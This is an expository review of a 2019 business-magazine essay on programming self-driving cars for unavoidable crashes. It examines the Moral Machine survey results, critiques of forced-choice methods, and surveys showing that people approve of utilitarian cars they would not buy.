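# "The Thorny Challenge of Making Moral Machines": Awad, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's 2019 essay on self-driving cars for business readers

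## The essay and the problem it puts to carmakers

An autonomous vehicle (AV), or self-driving car, drives without a human supervising it in real time. Such a car may one day face a crash in which every manoeuvre hurts someone. In this unavoidable-harm dilemma, the car's program determines who gets hurt, so someone must have decided this beforehand. Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues put the problem to manufacturers and regulators in *The Thorny Challenge of Making Moral Machines*, a six-page essay dated 15 November 2019.

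Edmond Awad was then a computer scientist at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jean-François Bonnefon worked at the Toulouse School of Economics. Azim Shariff was a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. Iyad Rahwan, also a computer scientist, held posts at the Media Lab and at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin.

Awad, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan wrote the essay for managers. It appeared in *AI and the Machine Age of Marketing*, a 2019 special issue of NIM Marketing Intelligence Review edited by Christian Hildebrand of the University of St. Gallen. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, a non-commercial research institute, publishes the magazine twice a year to pass on academic marketing research to people who might use it. Other articles in the issue cover chatbots, advertising that draws on people's digital footprints,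 and a voice-operated television remote. This essay is the only one in which what customers prefer to buy can lead to a stranger's death.

The essay opens by arguing that carmakers need rules for unavoidable crashes. It then presents two sets of survey evidence. The first comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, where visitors chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The second comes from asking Americans which cars they approve of and which they would buy. The essay ends with three pieces of advice.

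### An essay made from earlier papers

Most of the text will be familiar to readers who know the authors' research. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) stated the problem in nearly the same words in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which the journal Science published in 2016. The essay takes its list of the benefits of AVs, its drawing of three crash situations, its survey evidence on buyers and its closing paragraph from that paper. The essay's title comes from a line in that closing paragraph, which calls building ethical autonomous machines "one of the thorniest challenges in artificial intelligence today".

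The first piece of advice comes from *The Moral Machine experiment*, the 2018 report in Nature by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the website's results. It ended with a call to decide "as a community" what is right and wrong, which the essay repeats almost unchanged. The rest of the advice goes back to a 2017 commentary, *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, in which Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked for a "new social contract" and told the industry how to earn the public's trust. The commentary also contains the contrast between a driver's split-second reaction and a manufacturer's time to think, and the closing mention of hacking, liability and lost jobs.

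"Further reading" lists these three papers and a fourth, the article *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) wrote for engineers. Awad, the essay's first author, co-authored only the Nature paper of the four.

Reuse of this kind is normal in a magazine that exists to pass on research, but some of the sentences were out of date. The essay says self-driving cars have driven "thousands of miles" on real roads, a phrase Bonnefon and colleagues had used about Google's test cars about four years earlier. The shortening also removed a few steps of the argument, which readers have to find in the papers.

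### Why someone has to write the rule in advance

The argument starts from safety. "Experts agree", the authors write, that AVs could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents by removing those caused by driver error, tiredness, drunkenness or other human factors. The Science paper's only source for the number is a 2014 McKinsey Quarterly article by Gao, Hensley and Zielke on the future of the car industry. In the article for engineers, eight months before the essay, Bonnefon and colleagues placed a 90% cut in traffic fatalities among "the most optimistic estimates". AVs may also make mistakes of their own, so the share of accidents with a human cause is at best an upper limit on the share they would prevent. The argument does not depend on the exact figure, only on some crashes remaining.

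A few of the remaining crashes will be dilemmas. The authors grant that these look unlikely, but argue that even improbable events are bound to occur once millions of AVs are on the road. If a dilemma came up once in ten million trips, a fleet making ten million trips a day would face about one a day. Nobody knows the true rate, which Awad and colleagues, writing in Nature, called extremely hard to estimate even for human drivers, because those who die cannot report what they faced and those who survive may never have noticed that they had a choice. They concluded that society should agree on rules for these cases however rare they are.

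A driver in an emergency reacts in a split second, and Shariff and colleagues had pointed out that nobody can expect drivers in that position to follow a principle they worked out in calm reflection. They argued that a manufacturer has time to deliberate and therefore has the responsibility to do so. A car without explicit instructions for a dilemma will still do something, perhaps brake hard and stay in its lane, and that default also determines who gets hurt. The essay therefore concludes that someone must define the rules well before AVs become a common product.

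### Three crashes and three objectives

What would such a rule have to cover? The essay illustrates the problem with three situations:

- **Situation A:** the car kills several pedestrians, or swerves and kills one passer-by.
- **Situation B:** the car kills one pedestrian, or swerves and kills its own passenger.
- **Situation C:** the car kills several pedestrians, or swerves and kills its own passenger.

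*Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the Science paper, explains that in B and C the car swerves into an obstacle.

According to the essay, manufacturers and regulators must meet three "potentially incompatible" objectives: being consistent, avoiding public outrage, and not discouraging buyers. The essay explains how the last two conflict only later, in its advice on building trust. A car that puts its own passengers first risks public outrage, while one that minimizes casualties may scare consumers away. The essay does not work through how consistency comes into the conflict, but Bonnefon and colleagues do in the Science paper, where they compare situations A and C.

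If most people want the car to swerve in A, their preference fits a utilitarian rule, in the narrow sense of a rule that minimizes the number of casualties. A consistent manufacturer will apply the same rule in C, where the car again swerves and one person dies in place of several, but that person is now the passenger. Customers who think their own safety should come first then have a reason not to buy the car. They may act on it even if the situation almost never arises, because the authors expect such cases to stir strong feelings and therefore weigh more in people's decisions than their frequency warrants.

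The manufacturer could instead sell a self-protective car, one that gives extra or even absolute weight to its own passengers. "Save the passengers first, then minimize deaths among everyone else" is a consistent rule because it gives an answer in all three situations. It does worse on the second objective, avoiding public outrage. The essay's warning about outrage, taken from Shariff and colleagues, is about this kind of car. A third option is to protect passengers in some models or markets and minimize total deaths in others. That might keep buyers and the public content for a while, but it would be inconsistent.

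Whether the objectives conflict is therefore a factual question about what people condemn and what they will pay for, which is why the authors turn to surveys. If passengers were willing to ride in cars that might sacrifice them, a casualty-minimizing rule could satisfy all three objectives. Situation B poses a different problem because one person dies whichever way the car goes. A rule that only counts casualties can't decide between the two outcomes, so another principle is needed.

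### Too improbable and too simple?

An engineer might object that crashes like these are only of academic interest. They are versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot in which the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five people or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. The essay addresses this objection in only a few sentences. Four months later, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) went through the objections one at a time in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*.

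They largely concede that the standard scenario is improbable. For it to occur, a car must be travelling at an unsafe speed within sight of a crossing, its brakes must fail, there must be no other way to stop, and the pedestrians must stay where they are as if paralyzed. Their first answer is that a very rare crash can still have a very large effect on public trust. The 2017 commentary provides some evidence for this. When a driver died in May 2016 while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, every major news organization covered the death, which was true of none of the other 40,200 traffic deaths in the United States that year. But the Tesla had failed to brake for a lorry crossing its path, and the crash involved no choice between victims. It supports the claim that the public will notice crashes involving automation, but it is much weaker evidence that the public will care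 which rule a car followed.

Critics call the scenarios too simple because real accidents offer more than two possible actions, and nobody can foresee the result of each. Awad and colleagues reply that simple scenarios are better for measurement. If a survey described a realistic crash, with its weather, speeds and angles, researchers could not tell which detail had influenced the answers, and the finding would apply only to that crash. A bare scenario lets them vary one thing at a time. This is a fair defence of a survey method, but it does not turn the answers into a specification for a car, as the authors acknowledge. They left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely to force a hard choice, and they say the responses are not sufficient on their own to inform the programming of vehicles. In Nature they had already called their assumption that outcomes are certain technologically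 unrealistic.

Philosophers have argued both objections more forcefully. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, discusses Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to end up in a trolley case, while a car fast enough to end up in one is unlikely to have the control to decide anything. Keeling accepts this for the sake of argument but still thinks the cases are useful. The ideal gas law describes real gases fairly well, even though none of them is an ideal gas. Similarly, an imaginary crash can isolate a property that matters morally in messier crashes. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an AV could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. A rule that counts only casualties would require the AV to do this. Keeling finds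 that too demanding, and takes the case as evidence that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raise a different worry, that reasoning about risk is another kind of activity from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of choice under risk. The program considers the possible states of the world, ω₁ to ωₙ, for instance one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she does not. It assigns each state a probability, cr(ωᵢ), and assigns a value, u(xᵢ), to the outcome xᵢ that an action would have in that state. On the best-known decision rule it then picks the action with the highest sum

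cr(ω₁)u(x₁) + … + cr(ωₙ)u(xₙ).

Trolley cases bear on u, or what makes one outcome worse than another, but not on the probabilities. The program needs u whether or not there is any risk. This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it gives simplified cases a real but limited use. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) returned to the question of whether comparing self-driving car accidents to trolley cases helps at all.

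### The same trade-off in ordinary driving

The authors give a second, stronger answer to the objection that such situations are improbable, though it takes up only a sentence or two of the essay. They write that the trade-offs in the three situations will also occur in "much more frequent, but less extreme scenarios", where the car slightly raises the risk to one group rather than another. Elsewhere they call this the statistical trolley problem, the question of how to divide small risks among road users over millions of ordinary trips.

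Shariff illustrated the problem in Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) with a car that has a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. Programming the car to always keep a little closer to the bicycles may slightly lower the chance of hitting other vehicles and slightly raise the chance of hitting a cyclist. Almost every trip ends without a crash, but over millions or billions of such moments, either more cyclists or more passengers die, depending on where the car is programmed to drive.

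Awad and colleagues illustrated the choice with invented numbers in 2020. In their example, conventional cars kill 100 people, and either of two programs for AVs would reduce the total to 20. The last column is derived from their figures.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total | Cyclists' share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
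| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 | 95% |

Total deaths are the same under the two programs, so a rule that minimizes casualties gives no reason to prefer either. Both programs are safer than conventional cars for passengers and for cyclists. Under Program A, deaths fall by about four fifths among passengers and by three quarters among cyclists. Under Program B, nearly all of the passengers survive, but the cyclists, who did not choose the car and may get little from it, are barely safer than before. Moving from B to A would save 14 cyclists, but 14 more passengers would die. This is the same trade as in situation B of the essay's drawing, repeated fourteen times, except that nobody could identify the moment when the car made the choice.

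This version is harder for a carmaker to dismiss than the drawing, because it requires no brake failure or paralyzed pedestrians. Any program that steers a car past a bicycle has to leave some amount of room. It is also harder to solve, because a fair division of risk might depend on how many people cycle and how many ride in cars, which the example leaves open, and on whether those who gain from a risk are the ones who bear it. Awad and colleagues accept that answers to the all-or-nothing cases do not settle the statistical one, and offer them as a starting point for experiments on it.

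## What the essay reports from the Moral Machine survey

The essay summarizes the Moral Machine survey in two boxes and a chart. These give the main results but very little about the method, even though some of the results depend heavily on how the website presented its questions.

### How the survey worked

In each dilemma on the site, a car's brakes had failed, and the car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

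Each session had 13 dilemmas, as Awad and colleagues explain in Nature. One was entirely random. The other twelve included two on each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, younger against older, women against men, fit against large, and higher against lower social status. In those twelve, the program also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine attributes in all and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

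A conventional survey could not cover so many combinations, so the team built a website that people would want to play and share. After each session, visitors saw a summary comparing their choices with the average of everyone else's, and they could post it to their social networks. Between June 2016 and December 2017, the site collected 39.61 million decisions (rounded to 40 million in the essay) from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

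### What an effect of 0.49 means

The chart in the essay shows average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE is the probability that visitors spare a group with some attribute, such as being young, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varied. The age dilemmas set children against adults or elderly people, or adults against elderly people, in groups of the same size and with the same mix of men and women.

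For age, Awad and colleagues found an AMCE of 0.49. Since every dilemma spares exactly one of the two groups, the probabilities must also add up to one:

p(young) − p(old) = 0.49

p(young) + p(old) = 1

Adding the two lines gives 2 × p(young) = 1.49, so p(young) is about 0.745 and p(old) about 0.255. Visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four age dilemmas. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and 1 would mean unanimity. The AMCE for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

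The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers count. Late in the project they added a few in which both groups were of the same kind, such as young against young. In the supplement to the Nature paper, Awad and colleagues estimate that giving these equal weight would halve five of the nine effects, including the one for age. The effect for sparing more lives would stay the same, and the one for sparing pedestrians who cross legally would grow. They left the added dilemmas out because they thought including them would make the comparison between attributes unfair. That is reasonable, but including them would lower the age effect from 0.49 to about 0.25, and it might well no longer be among the three largest. The 0.49 comes from crashes in which age always separates the two groups, so it is weak evidence of how much age should count in an ordinary crash.

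### The results the essay passes on

The essay reports that the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over other animals, many people over a few, and the young over the old. Its chart shows weaker preferences for sparing lawful pedestrians, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers.

The essay adds that there was "not much variation" by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion. The Nature paper supports this. Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in an optional questionnaire, none of these characteristics shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and no group reversed a preference. For instance, both men and women leaned towards sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

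Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine AMCEs, and used an algorithm to group similar countries, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes China, Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

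The essay then lists links between a country's answers and its culture or economy, but gives no figures for them. Awad and colleagues report the figures elsewhere as Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same countries and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Characteristic of the country | Preference or pattern in the Moral Machine | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
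| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing lawful pedestrians | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Sparing lawful pedestrians | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Difference from American answers | 0.49 | 72 |

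These correlations are moderate. Squaring the largest gives 0.25, so individualism accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank on sparing more lives. The differences in behaviour can also be small. Awad and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation rise in the rule of law goes with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in the preference for lawful pedestrians.

The causes are uncertain, and the researchers say they did not try to establish them. The essay suggests that individualistic cultures care more about the number of lives saved because they value each individual more. That may be right, but the survey did not test it. The supplement says the inequality result may have arisen because people of higher status were overrepresented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries, and favoured people like themselves. A manager who reads only that unequal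 countries show "greater gaps" between rich and poor would not know about this possibility.

### Do the regions agree?

In its advice, the essay describes it as encouraging that "broad regions of the world displayed relative agreement". This seems hard to reconcile with the differences among the three clusters on age, status, gender and pets.

Much of the contrast comes from the scale. To compare the clusters, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each country's preferences were from the average country's, which makes a narrow spread look as wide as a broad one. On the original scale, the country plots in the supplement by Awad and colleagues show age effects from about 0.4 to 0.6. By the same arithmetic as before, visitors spared the younger group about 70% of the time in the countries with the weakest effect and 80% in those with the strongest, so even the lowest countries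 favored the young. For social status, the effects run from about 0.2 to 0.5, or from 60% to 75%. Countries therefore differ much more in how strong a preference is than in its direction.

More recent work on the same data supports a similar conclusion. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues treated 137 countries as voters to test rules for deciding which options a society should accept. From each country's answers, they estimated 24 numerical weights for the moral features of the dilemmas. They generated 100 random policies at a time, each also a set of 24 weights, and calculated which ones each country would approve. In half of their 60 simulated elections, a country approved the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that scored best on its weights. In the other half, it approved any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas where its weights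 gave a clear answer.

All 60 elections contained at least one policy that every country approved, as well as policies that most countries approved and at least one rejected. The unanimous approval is good evidence that the countries' preferences lean in a shared direction, because 137 countries with unrelated preferences would almost never all approve the same policy. It is weaker evidence that a real policy would win consent, because no one in those countries saw the policies and approval required agreement on only just over half of the clear cases.

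The exercise also hides disagreement within countries, because it treats each country as a single voter with averaged preferences. With an age effect of 0.49, about a quarter of all choices in the age dilemmas spared the older group. "Relative agreement" fairly describes national averages, but it does not mean that the people in a region agree with one another. Awad and colleagues are less optimistic in the supplement than in the essay, concluding that "universal regulations face an uphill battle" and will have to take differences between societies into account.

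### Who answered, and about what kind of crash

Awad et al. mention that more than two million people took part, but not that the participants were self-selected. About 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. The number of respondents per country in the cluster analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the "global preferences" in the chart are closer to an average of the site's visitors than of the world's population.

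If young men are overrepresented, another ten million answers from the same sources would make the estimates more precise without correcting the imbalance. Awad and colleagues checked for this problem in the United States by reweighting respondents to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects hardly changed, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. That is reassuring, but the method assumes that, say, a woman of 60 who visits a website about self-driving cars thinks like one who does not. The researchers call this a strong assumption and did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries.

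They also argue that their visitors resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to buy AVs early. This could make the sample more useful to a marketing department, but it helps a regulator much less, because the pedestrians an AV might hit include many people who will never buy one.

The essay also does not mention how artificial the dilemmas were. They treated outcomes as certain and left no doubt about whether a character was, for example, an executive, a criminal or an elderly woman, whereas a real car could identify people only with some uncertainty. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this in Nature and tell policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". A magazine article has to leave things out, but this warning would have taken one sentence and was addressed to some of the same readers.

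### What happens when equal treatment is an option

The most serious challenge to the results is that visitors could choose to spare the woman or the man, but could not say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered. Nature accepted their comment in September 2019, seven weeks before the essay's date, and published it in March 2020.

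Their first study surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly represented the American and British populations. One group had to choose, for each attribute, which kind of person the car should kill to save the other. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The other group could also choose to treat both kinds of people equally. In the first group, 87.7% saved women over men, but in the second, 97.9% chose to treat women and men equally, and about 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer for all eight attributes except the number of lives.

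The two gender figures are compatible. Someone who thinks gender should not count may still lean slightly one way when forced to choose, and the survey records that choice in the same way as a firm conviction. Bigman and Gray use race, which the Moral Machine left out, as an example. If the site had made people choose between black and white victims, the results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

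In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

Awad and colleagues published a reply alongside the comment. They point out that Moral Machine visitors could ignore age by deciding on some other difference between the groups, and that if millions had done this, the age effect would have been near zero. They concede that visitors could not directly state a preference for equality.

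Their second argument concerns the new survey's wording. The first two options specified whom the car would "kill", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. One could just as accurately describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the objection and run a version with 843 people in which the third option mentioned killing. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording clearly had some effect, but it did not fully explain the result. In this version, 92.6% still wanted the car to disregard gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

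The reply also contains new data from a page that Moral Machine visitors could open after a session. It had nine sliders, one for each attribute, which visitors could set to show how much each should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Awad and colleagues analysed the settings of 585,531 users who had moved at least one slider. Most favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and lawful pedestrians. For gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers, the most common setting was equality, which fits the weak effects in the original survey. The one clear mismatch was on social status, where visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to treat everyone the same. The researchers accept that the dilemmas may have measured an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

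The slider data are useful but do not settle the dispute. Each slider started at the preference estimated from the user's answers to the dilemmas just completed, not at the midpoint, and people often stay close to a suggested starting value. The researchers also ran the analysis using only the sliders that users moved, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The users were again self-selected, while Bigman and Gray's first survey came much closer to representing the general population of two countries.

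Of the three preferences that the essay puts first, sparing more lives has the best support, because people express it in every version of the question. The new survey did not ask about animals. The preference for sparing the young is in doubt, since people show it strongly under one method but most want age ignored under the other.

Researchers now also use the nine effects to measure how closely language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, match human judgments. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on the dilemmas and found that a tenfold increase in size brings a model about 21% closer to the human results. This comparison keeps the flaw of the forced choice, because a model that gave no weight to social status would score as less similar to humans, even though equal treatment was the most common setting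 on the status slider.

### Should public opinion decide?

Even a perfect survey would leave a more basic objection to letting people's answers determine how a car treats a stranger. What most people prefer may be unjust, and they may not have thought about it for long.

Awad and colleagues do not think public preferences should directly determine the rules for self-driving cars. In Nature they write that these preferences need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and the supplement states that the team does not endorse valuing some people above others. They argue for asking the public because people who find a car's rules repugnant can refuse to buy it or oppose its presence on the road, and then even a rule that every ethicist supports would save nobody. A government may have good reasons to forbid distinctions by age, as Germany's ethics code does. It should still know that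 many people want to protect children, so that it can explain its decision and prepare for the anger when a self-driving car kills a child.

This is a good reason to study public opinion, but the survey did not measure how strongly people would react. Visitors chose between two outcomes without saying how angry they would be about the other one, or whether it would stop them from buying a car. Awad and colleagues treat a strong backlash over a child's death as inevitable, but Bigman and Gray's findings suggest that a carmaker could also face one if the public learned that it had programmed its cars to value older people less.

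## Why people approve of cars they would not buy

The essay cites "another online study" of US residents as evidence on which cars people would buy. The study was actually six surveys, which Bonnefon and colleagues ran between June and November 2015 and reported in the Science paper. They recruited 1,928 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

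### The six surveys

In Study 1, 182 people considered a self-driving car that must kill either ten pedestrians or its one passenger, and 76% judged it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how manufacturers should program such cars, on a scale from 0 (always put the passenger first) to 100 (minimize deaths). The median answer was 85, but it fell to 70 when they were asked how manufacturers would actually program the cars. People expected the cars to be, if anything, less utilitarian than they should be, so they were not afraid that the cars would sacrifice passengers too readily.

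Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved and was already strong at five. The essay mentions the rise but not the 23%.

In Study 3, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, either alone or with someone else. Even with a family member aboard, they rated the sacrifice as slightly more moral than not, with a 95% confidence interval for the average of 54 to 66 out of 100. But their median likelihood of buying a utilitarian car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a self-protective car.

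The 267 people in Study 4 each divided 100 points among several programs three times, based on how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three. So people were avoiding a car that might kill them, rather than any car that might kill someone.

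The last two surveys were about the law. The 376 people in Study 5 judged sacrifices that a human driver or a program made to save one or ten pedestrians. They found the sacrifice about equally moral whether a driver or a program made it (median 70), but were more willing to have the law require it of a program than of a driver. Average support for a legal requirement was still below the midpoint of the scale in every version, and was highest for a program that saved ten people (confidence interval 33 to 46).

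Study 6 asked 393 people how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car with and without a government regulation requiring it to minimize casualties. The median likelihood was 21 with the regulation and 59 without it.

### Why this is a social dilemma

An example with invented numbers shows why these answers form a social dilemma. Suppose a million people each own an AV and also walk, all about equally often. Every year there are ten crashes in which a car must kill either ten pedestrians or its one passenger. If all the cars are self-protective, 100 pedestrians die. If all are utilitarian, ten passengers die. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of death in such a crash, in chances per million.

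| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Own car is utilitarian | 10 | 110 |
| Own car is self-protective | 0 | 100 |

A self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by ten in a million, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses one for this reason, everyone faces a risk of 100 in a million instead of 10. Each person is best off owning the only self-protective car. The answers to Study 4 lean that way, as people welcomed utilitarian cars on the road more than they wanted to own one.

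The example depends on everyone walking. An owner who walks less than a tenth as much as the average person is safer when all cars are self-protective, so that owner has a conflict of interest with pedestrians rather than a dilemma.

### How a life-saving rule could cost lives

Governments often deal with social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of laws that require children to be vaccinated before they start school. A law requiring utilitarian cars would likewise lower the risk for everyone in the table from 100 to 10. But people can avoid the law by not buying an AV at all, and the conventional car they keep is probably more dangerous than either kind of AV.

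Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people a year in some region, self-protective AVs would kill 11, and utilitarian AVs would kill 10. Replacing every car then saves 89 lives a year without the law and 90 with it. If the law puts off more than one buyer in 90, it causes more deaths than it prevents for as long as those people keep their old cars. A far smaller fall than the one from 59 to 21 in Study 6 would be enough, though that result is not a sales forecast. If dilemmas were rarer, losing even fewer buyers would cancel the law's benefit.

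Bonnefon and colleagues therefore concluded in their paper's abstract that regulation may be necessary but also counterproductive, because delayed adoption could cause more deaths than utilitarian programs prevent. The essay reports only that participants disliked the regulation and would be less willing to buy the cars. It leaves out the finding regulators most need, that such a rule might increase the number of deaths.

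### How much weight the purchase answers can bear

These surveys recorded what people said they would buy, at a time when no such car was on sale. Participants had just imagined a crash in which the car might kill them, whereas a real buyer would also think about price, comfort and the car's overall safety record. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the US population.

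The surveys also treated every outcome as certain, although a passenger whose car hits a barrier may well survive. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* notes that experiments on these dilemmas had mostly ignored the risk of injury. A buyer who expects to survive such a crash has less reason to refuse a utilitarian car.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not persist. The essay repeats their findings four years later without the warning.

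The reluctance to buy in the 2015 surveys more likely came from the utilitarian rule than from fear of the subject itself. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested for such fear in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. They had 369 Americans read three crash dilemmas, some before answering questions about AVs and some afterwards. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, willingness to buy an AV averaged about 3 on a seven-point scale in both groups, with no detectable difference between them.

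Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) found no sign that a wish to look good explained people's willingness to sacrifice themselves for several others. Their study in Germany, *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested whether people only pretend to approve of self-sacrifice, using a questioning technique that hides each person's answer from the researchers.

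### Buyers who also walk

In a 2017 commentary on the Science paper, Rose Martin and colleagues objected more specifically that the surveys had people imagine themselves in the car, although everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the objection in an experiment. They asked 300 people to divide £50,000 between a utilitarian car, which would swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and a self-protective car, which would stay on course. Those who imagined themselves as the passenger put about £20,000 on the utilitarian car and £30,000 on the self-protective one, showing the same reluctance seen in 2015. Those told they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £40,000 on the utilitarian car. A repeat with another 300 people gave similar results.

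This is a large effect, but it does not show that the wording created the dilemma. The researchers describe the second version as giving even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. At even odds, both programs are equally dangerous to the person answering, who then has no selfish reason to prefer either and can choose by the number of lives saved. An actual buyer does not face even odds, because the program in their car affects them almost entirely as its passenger, while their risk on foot depends on other people's cars. The second version is closer to the position of a voter choosing one rule for every car, and the result suggests that support for regulation might grow if a government presented it that way.

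A third experiment, also with 300 people, weakens the 2015 finding that people morally approve of utilitarian cars. Participants who imagined only the passenger's perspective, with a family member next to them, rated staying on course an average of 1.2 points more moral than swerving, which is what the utilitarian program would do.

### Results from other countries

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan and found a much smaller gap between approving and buying. In the UK, 55.3% thought all AVs should save the most lives, and 45.7% would choose that program for themselves. In Japan, the most popular program protected pedestrians; 54.6% wanted it in all cars and 56.9% in their own.

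When people imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car, the share choosing a car that protects its occupants rose from 23.4% to 57% in the UK and from 15.6% to 40.2% in Japan. The gap between approving and buying seems to depend heavily on whom buyers picture in the car, so an advertisement showing children in the back seat might be enough to widen it.

Takaguchi and colleagues also had people choose between cars at different prices. The average British respondent disliked moving from a car that saves the most lives to one that protects its occupants as much as a price rise of about £3,170. That is the opposite of what we would expect from the 2015 surveys, although respondents were not asked to picture a relative in the car when making these choices.

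The regulation result held up better, with the important difference that British willingness to buy also fell under a rule protecting occupants. On a seven-point scale, it fell from 5.13 when the question specified no program to 4.14 if all cars had to save the most lives, and to 4.13 if all cars had to protect their occupants. Fear of being sacrificed presumably doesn't explain the second drop, so at least part of the resistance may be to having no choice.

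Takaguchi and colleagues propose letting owners choose their car's program. About 77% of the British respondents would buy at least one of the three cars offered, while only 47% would buy if every car protected its occupants. Letting owners choose would avoid the regulation paradox because there would be no regulation, but pedestrians would bear the risk from the owners' choices. The researchers answer that dilemmas are rare and that getting people out of conventional cars matters more. They also suggest a compromise in which owners choose at first and a single rule applies once AVs have replaced nearly all other cars, when people could no longer avoid the rule by keeping an old car. Both samples were small and came from online panels, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

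In *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles*, Liu reports that 580 participants in China, like the Americans, were more inclined to use self-protective cars. But they judged self-protective and utilitarian cars equally right. If people see nothing wrong with a self-protective car, they feel no conflict between their conscience and what they buy, even though pedestrians are in just as much danger.

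In their German experiments, Mayer and colleagues randomly assigned people to make the moral judgments as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, but did not ask about buying. In a sample of 365 from an online panel, most people in each role would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians, though passengers were the least willing. When sacrificing the passenger would save only one pedestrian, most pedestrians and observers still preferred to do so, whereas only 23% of the Americans in Study 2 had approved of this.

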